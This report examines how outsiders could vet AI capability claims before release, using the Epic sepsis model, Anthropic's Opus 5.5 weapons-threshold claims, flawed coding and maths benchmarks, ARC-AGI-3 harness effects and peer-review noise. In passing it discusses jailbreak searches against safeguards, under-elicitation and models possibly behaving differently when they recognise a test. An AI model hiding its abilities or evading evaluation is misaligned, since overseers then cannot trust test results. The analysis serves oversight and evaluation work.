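# Independent Vetting of AI Capability Claims Before Deployment

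## What a capability claim is and how it comes to justify a release

Independent vetting of AI capability claims means that someone other than an AI system's developer checks the developer's claims about the system before anyone relies on them in deciding to use it. A capability claim is a statement about what a system can do, cannot do or does reliably, including how well it works once its safeguards are on. These claims appear in advertising, in documentation for hospitals and other buyers, and in the safety documents that AI companies publish with new models. When a hospital connects a prediction tool to its wards or a company opens a model to the public, someone has accepted a claim about how the system will perform. Both count as deployment, as does using a system inside the developer's own company.

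### A check that came after deployment

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and patients treated early are more likely to survive. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which reads a patient's record and scores the risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. It was a fairly simple statistical formula, much simpler than today's language models. Epic had developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

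Three years later, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an outside evaluation of the Epic model. It retrospectively covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Epic model's AUC was 0.63, "substantially worse" than the performance Epic had reported.

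In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, accepted Epic's analysis but disagreed with how the company defined sepsis and its onset. Epic's definition used billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and clinically irrelevant. Epic replied that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit attending physicians and nurses. That may be true, but changing the threshold would not change the AUC of 0.63, which summarises performance across all possible thresholds. The later *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives another likely cause of the discrepancy, which is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so some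 of the model's apparent predictive ability may have come from the doctors' own judgement.

In other hospitals' tests, the original model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In 2022 Epic released a second version, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis, that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. The new version's AUC was between 0.83 and 0.86 in Epic's internal tests. This time the claim held up reasonably well. Across 227,091 encounters at four health systems, Wong and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, which ran silently on the same patients.

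The new version still raises many false alarms. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The results also leave out patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count. This exclusion follows from Epic's own guidance and removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model.

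### Four kinds of claim

Epic's claim was about fitness for one job in one kind of place. Developers of general-purpose models also make other kinds of claims. Examples include claims about Claude Opus 5.5, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released on 22 September 2026.

The simplest capability claim is that a system can do a task. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model succeeded 39 times out of 40 when asked to cut load times across every page of a web app. That count gives a buyer some evidence of reliability. The announcement also mentions a tester who used the model to complete a 680,000-line code migration in less than a day, which shows only that it happened once.

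An absence claim, by contrast, is a claim that a system lacks an ability or stays below a stated level of it. One example is Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 does not have the capabilities the company associates with novel chemical and biological weapons. A single success would refute such a claim, but repeated failures support it only to the extent that the tests were hard, numerous and well run. How many tests are needed is a statistical question, covered in its own section below.

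Claims that safeguards hold are easy to confuse with absence claims, but they concern whether users can reach a dangerous ability that the model may well have. Anthropic states that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" in Opus 5.5, a jailbreak being an input that gets a model past its safeguards. Taken literally, this statement reports the result of a search, so its value depends on how thorough the search was. Because the two kinds of claim differ, testers need different versions of the model to check them. To measure what Opus 5.5 could contribute to a covert influence campaign, Anthropic ran a variant with reduced safety training, since a refusal would otherwise have looked like an inability. To measure safeguards, a tester needs the system as customers will get it.

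A claim that an AI system is fit for a particular use depends on the people and place involved as well as the software. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the second Epic model needed its alarm set at 14 in Michigan and at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so the same score meant different things at the two sites. Regulators do not always ask for evidence that a system works in its intended setting. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of roughly 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. Most of the recalled devices from public companies had never gone through clinical testing, and many of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

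All four kinds of claim can go beyond what their tests support. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), distinguishes a criterion, which a test can measure directly, from a construct, which it cannot. Arithmetic accuracy is a criterion, and intelligence is a construct. A good arithmetic score may support the claim that a model can be used as a calculator while providing very little support for the claim that it is intelligent. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The brief reduces the check for this to asking what the developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match.

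### From test to release: the Opus 5.5 weapons claim

Anthropic makes its claim about weapons in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's policy sets two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A capability threshold is a level of ability that the developer has tied in advance to some action. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make, obtain and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the very specialised experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need for work on novel weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

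Several decisions lie between a test and a conclusion like that one, and an outsider could check something at each of them.

| Step | What the developer decides | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Which tasks stand in for the ability (a fixed set with a scoring rule is a benchmark) | Whether the tasks cover the main routes to harm and have construct validity |
| Harness | The software, tools and settings through which the model runs | Whether the result survives a different harness |
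| Elicitation | How much effort goes into bringing out the model's best performance | Whether more time, computing or better prompts raise the score |
| Score | Who or what grades the answers | Whether a fresh grader, given the same transcripts, agrees |
| Interpretation | What the scores mean for the ability in question | Whether another reading fits the same results |
| Comparison with a threshold | Whether the ability reaches the stated level | Whether the developer fixed the wording before it saw the results |
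| Release | Who gets the model, and with which safeguards | Whether the system on sale is the one the developer tested |

The task set for CB-2 has to consist of proxies, since nobody can safely ask a model for a new weapon and see whether it works. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), accepts such proxies on condition that evaluators validate them with experts in the field. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across the company's tests, and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Much of the evidence that matters is therefore about Mythos 5.1.

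*Review of the CB risk determination*, an assessment of that evidence by outsiders posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. It was based on public documents and written after the release, so it was not vetting in the strict sense, but it shows what a proper check could have examined. Most of the case rested on human experts who worked with the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance lacking. There may have been fewer than ten of these experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few graders, one person's opinion can strongly affect the result.

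The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic had elicited the model's full ability in one automated test, which asks the model to analyse and design RNA sequences. Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). The reviewers priced the tokens at $50, compared with $150 to $250 for each hour of a scientist's time, and estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They asked Anthropic to show how the score changes with a larger budget. This is the right request, because their concern would be resolved if the score levelled off.

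UK AISI said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the ceiling of what a motivated user might get out of a model. Its list of elicitation methods includes better prompts, extra training, and scaffolding, which is software around the model that gives it tools or queries it repeatedly. Readers of a system card have to trust the developer's description of its elicitation. Six days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected "a 1M token limit" in one section to "an unlimited token budget". The correction was honest, but hardly anyone without the test records could have prompted it.

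The next step is to interpret the results. The statement that Opus 5.5 did not improve on "several" of the disqualifying weaknesses leaves open the possibility that it improved on others. An outsider with access to the results could ask for the full list. Comparing a new model with an earlier one saves work when models arrive every few weeks, and it is reasonable if the judgement about the earlier model was sound. However, any mistake in that judgement carries over to each later model.

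Anthropic wrote its own threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, and can change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated version among the recent changes to the company's policy. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, the older wording was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the newer wording requires that a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the newer wording looks harder to meet, and a checker would want to know whether any model would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. UK AISI's stated goal was to define in advance which test results count as above a threshold, whereas CB-2, at least in these descriptions, calls for a judgement about substitution and specifies no deciding score.

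Because Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, the absence claim could not by itself justify deployment. The company released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards it had applied to the earlier models Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The decision therefore depends on both the claim that the model cannot do the work of top specialists on a new weapon and the claim that the safeguards will stop it from helping with known ones.

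METR (2026), one of the outside evaluators Anthropic brought in before release, examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research and development at Anthropic. METR noted that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold", and the work did not cover weapons. A developer can therefore truthfully announce that outsiders tested a model even if none of them checked a given claim.

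### The claimant's position

The developer makes the decisions at nearly every step in the table. It designs or picks the test, runs it, interprets the result, compares the result with a threshold it set itself, and earns money if the result permits a release. UK AISI gives this conflict of interest as a reason for third-party evaluation, since an evaluator without it can also choose which risks to examine. (It thought the science was too immature for such evaluations to certify a system as safe.) The conflict matters even when nobody cheats, because a defensible choice can still favor the developer. Epic's use of billing codes was defensible, but it produced a more flattering number than the definition the Michigan team preferred. A developer makes dozens of choices like that during an evaluation, and most are never published.

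A developer's conflict of interest can lead it to overstate or understate what a model can do, depending on the claim. To show an ability, it needs a high score, so it has every reason to find the best prompt, allow a generous budget and pick tasks the model is good at. The likely error is overstatement, as it is for claims of fitness for use. For an absence claim, a low score helps the developer and takes no effort to get. A team with a launch date can run a hard test once, watch the model fail, and move on. Had Anthropic been selling Mythos 5.1 as a designer of RNA sequences, it would have had a strong reason to find out what the model could do with ten million tokens. Safeguard claims share this weakness, because a search for jailbreaks that finds none helps the developer however short it was.

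Sometimes the same results have to serve both purposes. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 meets or exceeds its predecessors, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, on every cyber evaluation in the card, and that Anthropic sees no indication that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities. The higher scores will appeal to customers who defend networks, but they also make it more important to check the claim about novel capabilities.

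There is also some evidence that Anthropic has been cautious. It chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks in Opus 5.5 while its filters still blocked too many harmless requests, which inconveniences its customers, and the outside reviewers eventually agreed with it about CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. But a checker cannot assume caution and has to test for whichever error would suit the developer. This can be fairly easy when the claim is that a model has an ability, because the checker can try tasks the developer did not choose. When the claim is that a model lacks an ability, the checker has to work harder than the developer did to make the model succeed. For its capability tests of Opus 5.5, METR had API access over 10 business days.

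## How a deployment check differs from benchmark publication and peer review

A deployment check determines whether the evidence for a capability claim is good enough to release the system. Developers can usually support a claim with a benchmark score or a peer-reviewed paper, and outsiders are often involved in both. But benchmarks are meant to compare systems and peer review is meant to select papers for publication, so a good result in either doesn't mean that anyone has made this check.

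### Who checks a benchmark score

Academics, non-profits and AI companies all write benchmarks. Anyone with access to a model can run one, and often the model's own developer runs it and publishes the score. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, point out that these tests, unlike a university entrance exam, have no proctors, identity checks or appeals. A team can train its model on the test questions, or report only the results it likes.

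The tasks can also be faulty. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, uses real problems that people reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the problem report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It succeeds if the new code passes tests that the model cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers then routinely quoted scores on it when they released new models.

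In February 2026, OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, an audit of benchmark problems it had selected itself. The audit covers 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details the description never mentioned. For example, one problem's tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that gives the function another name will fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One problem's tests cover three bugs in a mathematical function, though its description mentions only one.

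The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which a strong model had struggled with, so one would expect more faulty tests among them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500, though the unaudited problems may include more unfair ones. Even 82 is a lot when scores are high, because a model that solved every other problem would score about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

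The audit also found that models had evidently seen some of the problems and fixes in training, which pushes scores upwards. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem text from memory. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. A SWE-bench Verified score therefore contains some unfair failures and some unearned passes, and nobody can tell from the score how many of each.

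OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro, which it later audited too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the 731 (27.4%) to be broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

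The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Overly lenient tests could explain much of this, since the engineers picked them as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. The model may have passed the other broken tasks from memory or by guessing what the hidden tests required.

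An outsider had found similar problems in a separate audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. The audit found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The post's author raised the problem with the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. Others had already started to rely on the scores. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, had added the benchmark to its public dashboard to "ground AI safety discussions", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

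These faults had mild consequences. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that OpenAI named no replacement, and that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index. OpenAI says that evaluation results inform its deployment and safety decisions, but neither audit examines whether a particular release had relied on the faulty scores.

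Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps tighter control of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. Expert mathematicians write and vet the problems, nearly all of which stay private, and Epoch runs the models itself. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. These controls did not keep out mistakes either. In May 2026, Epoch announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. When human reviewers finished in June, the figure was 42%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

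Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news aggregator page that repeats Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose after the correction but the ranking of models stayed much the same. If that is right, the old version still ranked models' mathematical ability fairly well but understated how good all of them were. That may not matter to a buyer choosing between two models. But a developer that has promised to take precautions once a model reaches a certain level of ability needs accurate scores, because a model looks safer than it is when errors in the answer key cause its correct answers to be marked wrong.

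*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that much of the confusion about benchmarks comes from using one score for different purposes. Engineers rerun a benchmark to see whether a change has broken something, and they can accept a wrong score as long as it is wrong in the same way each time. Users read a leaderboard to pick a model. Scientists want to know what the field can do overall, which El Filali and Bedar consider the most fragile use because there is no agreed definition of abilities such as reasoning. Deciding whether to deploy a system differs from all three uses because someone has to set a standard beforehand and act on the result.

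Computer-checked proofs solve part of the marking problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* introduces 68 problems for which models have to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. No human or AI has to grade the proofs, but each problem still has to be translated into Lean correctly. Epoch had an AI translate 18 of the 68 and warns that there may be errors.

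### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Even without faulty tasks, one model can get very different scores on the same benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and how to win, and people can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the benchmark, runs official tests itself. When it introduced this service, it explained that others who report scores often differ in how they choose the data and prompt the model.

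In September 2026 ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, with two harnesses, or software setups. The Standard harness gives models from all companies the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs (rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

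| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

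The two figures that made headlines, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different effort settings. This hardly matters here, because every score with the Provider Adapter harness is higher than every score with the Standard one. Running Astra at its lowest effort setting with the adapter also cost less than running it at its highest setting without it.

News coverage soon mixed up the harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol was tested with the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI had already complained about Sol's score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official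 harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, and OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model. That argument is reasonable, and so is ARC Prize's wish for a test that treats all companies' models alike. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

The 62.7% score supports the claim that Astra is much better than Sol at these games under the same conditions. It may also give a company that plans to run Astra through its own simple software a rough idea of what to expect. The score would be poor evidence for an absence claim, such as that Astra cannot reliably find its way in unfamiliar environments, because different software around the same model raised it to nearly 100%. Anyone checking an absence claim should use the strongest harness that a real user could put together.

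The 99.9% result supports the claim that Astra can do this kind of task with OpenAI's memory features, so it is closer to what customers with those features would get. ARC Prize also tested roughly 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. At maximum effort with the adapter, the model needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of the levels. Unlike most real work, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

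OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the 99.9% as one of the model's achievements. It also tells users they can trust Astra with tasks more than before because it understands their intentions better. This is a claim that Astra is fit for use, and neither score tests it. The games involve no user whose instructions the model could misread, and a wrong move has no consequences outside the game. Checking the claim would require giving Astra real tasks from the people who are supposed to rely on it.

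### Would supervised exams help?

Wohnig and colleagues want AI tests to work more like proctored exams. They propose PeerBench, a system in which a network of "validators" writes and runs the tests. Validators must verify their identities and put down a deposit, which they can lose if they cheat or write bad tests.

A round takes about a month. Each validator writes a secret set of questions and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that others can later confirm the questions weren't swapped. The validator then runs the models and publishes fingerprints of their answers. A public source of random numbers determines which questions the validator must reveal. Other validators check these against the fingerprints, rerun the tests and look for discrepancies. At the end of the round, all the questions become public and are never used for scoring again. The validators also rate one another's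 tests, and higher-rated tests count for more in a model's final score.

This would make it much harder to memorise the answers. It would also prevent selective reporting, since companies would have to enter a model for a category before the round begins. The paper has sensible answers to several other worries. Researchers could practise on the retired questions, and a rotating board could guard against bias in questions that outsiders cannot see. To keep costs down, an existing body such as NIST, the American standards agency, could host the tests, funded by a mixture of fees and public money. But the scoring system has to withstand collusion among validators, and Wohnig and colleagues leave that system to future work.

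PeerBench, as it stands, would also be of limited use for vetting. To avoid contamination, it scores only models released before the validators wrote their questions, so it cannot inform the decision to release them. It also tests every model in an identical environment. This is fair, but it has the same drawback as ARC Prize's Standard harness, because some models may be capable of much more in a setup that suits them. Wohnig and colleagues present PeerBench as an addition to open benchmarks. It could produce good evidence for later decisions, such as whether to give a model already on the market access to more sensitive work.

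### What peer reviewers check

Peer reviewers work from a written paper. At NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, they read and score their assigned papers and discuss them with one another and with the authors. Their listed duties do not include running the authors' model. In 2021, more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers handled 9,122 submissions, and authors waited four months from the deadline for a decision.

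NeurIPS has twice measured how repeatable its acceptance decisions are by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or about 26%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports disagreement on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on about 35%.

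The 77% agreement rate overstates how consistent the committees were. The 882 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, which count as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on about 27%. Most of the other agreements were rejections. Of the papers one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected 50.6%, so about half of the accepted papers would have been different if NeurIPS had repeated the process. The committees agreed even less on which papers to highlight at the conference. One picked 29 and the other 25, with only 3 in common.

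Newer estimates are similar. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in reviewing at another conference, ICLR, and reproduces the 2021 disagreement rate in a simulation. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) draws on reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Independent reviewers agreed in 61% of comparisons between pairs of papers, where guessing would give 50%.

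Cortes and Lawrence offer an explanation for the noise. They treat each score as a sum:

score = *f* + *b* + *ε*

Here *f* is the part of a paper's quality on which its reviewers agree, *b* is how generous a reviewer is in general, and *ε* is that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. In the 2014 data, the variances of *f*, *b* and *ε* were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once the organisers have corrected for generosity, about half of the variation in scores comes from opinions that other reviewers don't share.

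Peer reviewers judge whether a paper is new and interesting as well as whether it is correct, and many papers could reasonably go either way. The committees' disagreement over about a quarter of papers therefore doesn't mean that two teams of safety evaluators would disagree about a quarter of all claims. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted borderline decisions as agreements, the disagreement fell to 16%. Other results from 2021 are more worrying for vetting. Four papers got past one committee before the conference rejected them for a "fatal flaw", and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. One committee flagged 23 papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

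Peer review can tolerate this much noise because a wrong rejection is rarely final. Cortes and Lawrence traced where 680 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 eventually appeared. The rejected papers with lower reviewer scores tended to get fewer citations, but there was no such relationship among the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. They also warn that agreement doesn't prove a decision is right, since two committees could agree perfectly if both just counted references. American courts, the subject of the next section, treat peer review as only one factor when they screen expert evidence.

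### A proposal for safety claims at NeurIPS

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) want reviewers to ask for more evidence when a paper claims that a powerful model is safe enough. They argue that papers provide less evidence as the stakes rise, which they call the "evidential inversion". Readers who doubt an ordinary image-recognition result can usually get the code, model and test images and rerun the experiment. But if they doubt that a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) found no dangerous help with weapons, they usually get a prose summary without the test protocol.

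The paper's account of how reproducible each type of claim is rests partly on judgement, but other evidence supports the general complaint. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a transparency index on which AI developers averaged 40 points out of 100 in 2025. They also discuss Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 with a technical report and a risk assessment. UK AISI tested the model as well, but Anthropic had redacted key sections of its risk assessment, and outsiders could not reproduce the evidence for the model's safety.

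The proposal would require authors to attach a claim inventory to any paper that uses its results to argue that a model is below a danger threshold, adequately safeguarded or fit for release. A paper that only reports a score would be exempt. For each claim, the inventory would give the claim's scope, the material needed to check it, how much of that material the authors will disclose, and the remaining uncertainty. Authors would also have to state which version of the model they tested, in what environment, and with what software around it. Hardly anyone would have compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% if every news report had included such a statement about Astra's result.

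How far a claim can go then depends on its disclosure tier.

- Tier 1, public disclosure, is the default. The authors publish the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, so that others can rerun the test. The claim gets full support.
- Tier 2, controlled disclosure, is for material that would be dangerous to publish. A confidential panel examines it and publishes a statement on whether the evidence is adequate. The claim gets strong but qualified support.
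- Tier 3, restricted disclosure, is for evidence that even a confidential panel cannot see. Authors may mention the claim as context, but they may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release.

In the paper's invented tier 2 case, researchers claim, based on 2,400 test prompts, that a model's help with weapons stays below a set level. The panel finds the claim adequately supported but adds caveats. The AI judge that graded the answers disagreed with most human graders about 8% of the time in a sample of 200, and the researchers did not allow for this error. They also tested the model without the software that would let it act as an agent, and did not check whether it behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a test.

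A real example is Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 falls short of the company's threshold for novel weapons, CB-2. The claim might qualify for tier 2 if a panel could examine the test records, but it would fall in tier 3 if Anthropic refused to show them to anyone.

NeurIPS would begin with a checklist in the first year and try out the confidential panel in the second. Its five to seven members would handle at most five papers per conference, which Vishwarupe and colleagues expect to take 200 to 300 hours in total. From the third year, published papers would carry a label showing how far others could check them, and authors who claimed confidentiality in bad faith would risk rejection.

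Vishwarupe and colleagues reply to five objections. One is that some safety evidence is too dangerous to share. They answer that ethics boards already review patients' records in confidence, and that the panel would work the same way. Another objection is that strict rules would drive companies away. They respond that if a company cannot show its evidence even to a confidential panel, readers learn something about the claim. They admit that a panel could leak secrets or grow too close to the companies, and suggest fixed terms, logs of who opened which files, and a five-year bar on reviewing former collaborators. The paper is inconsistent about who could serve on the panel. The main text allows only unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI safety institutes, while an appendix also allows people from evaluators such as METR.

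Another objection is that even a reproducible test result may not carry over to real use. The paper accepts this and says only that stating the test conditions clearly makes the gap visible. That seems right. A hospital could not have concluded that the Epic Sepsis Model would work on its own wards just because the model's internal results were reproducible.

The reply to the remaining objection, that AI companies do not need NeurIPS's approval, is less convincing. Vishwarupe and colleagues say that companies submit their most significant technical work to the conference because peer review gives it legitimacy. That may be true of new methods, but Anthropic made its claims about Opus 5.5 in a system card. A four-month review would be too slow for companies that release new models every few weeks, and the panel could handle only a few claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues do not claim that their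 proposal would govern deployment, and they say that NeurIPS would not certify any model as safe. Still, the rule for tier 3 would make sense outside conferences too, since a release shouldn't depend on a claim if nobody outside the company can examine the evidence for it.

### When a release depends on the answer

A deployment check tests whether the evidence for a particular claim is good enough for a particular release. The developer wants to deploy the system, so the developer should have to show that the evidence is good enough. With a benchmark, critics tend to have to show that something is wrong. The faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, for example, counted towards published scores until somebody found them.

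The consequences of a mistake also differ. If a conference accepts a bad paper, other researchers can ignore or refute it, but if a hospital accepts a bad claim about a sepsis model, patients may get treatment too late. Rejecting a good system also does harm, because patients go without something that could have helped them. A checker therefore has to weigh the two errors for each release, and the balance may be different for a tool that summarises meetings than for one that could help make a weapon.

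Benchmarks are better than deployment checks for comparing models. Epoch and ARC Prize can put many models through the same test and follow progress over years, whereas METR had 10 business days with Opus 5.5 and was addressing a question specific to Anthropic. Anyone can also look for mistakes in public tasks, as the LessWrong author did without needing permission from Scale AI or any model developer. When a deployment check relies on confidential tests, a faulty task could go unnoticed for much longer.

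Peer review is better than a deployment check at judging methods. An evaluator with only days to finish has little time to ask whether its kind of test measures the right thing, while reviewers have weeks to consider this and authors can respond. Reviewers at NeurIPS don't know who wrote a paper, and authors can't choose their reviewers. The organizers also know roughly how noisy the conference's decisions are. Evaluators could learn how noisy their own decisions are by having two teams check the same claim separately, though this would double the work.

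The last column of the table describes a check that a release depends on. Many current checks have less access or cannot change the release decision.

| | Benchmark publication | Peer review | Deployment check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How does this system score on the same tasks as others? | Is this paper sound and interesting enough to publish? | Is the evidence for this claim good enough for this release? |
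| Burden of proof | Critics have to find the faults in a score | Authors have to persuade reviewers, who largely take the reported results on trust | The developer has to support its claim |
| Access | The model, through an ordinary interface, and often the tasks | The paper, and sometimes code or data | The model, if necessary without its safeguards, and the developer's test records |
| Timing | At any time, often on launch day | Over several months, whatever the release date | Before the decision to deploy |
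| Cost of wrongly accepting | Buyers and researchers trust an inflated score | A weak paper enters the literature | Users or the public may come to harm |
| Cost of wrongly rejecting | A capable model looks weak, and a dangerous ability may go unnoticed | Authors lose time and submit elsewhere | People have to wait for a useful system |
| Consequence of failure | Maintainers correct or withdraw the benchmark, or users abandon it | The conference rejects the paper | The developer delays or restricts the release, or narrows its claim |

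## Screening evaluation evidence the way courts screen expert testimony

A developer that has to support its claim will choose its own evidence, and someone has to decide whether that evidence is any good. Courts have the same problem with expert witnesses. The side that calls an expert usually pays for the testimony, and jurors can rarely judge the science for themselves. In American federal courts, the judge can therefore exclude expert testimony before the jury hears it. In this admissibility screening, the judge decides whether the evidence is reliable and relevant enough to consider. The jury later weighs the remaining evidence, deciding how much of it to believe.

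### How judges came to screen experts

For much of the twentieth century, judges mainly asked what other scientists thought of a method. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a lie detector test because the technique lacked "general acceptance" among scientists. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in a reference manual for judges, explains how three Supreme Court decisions changed this.

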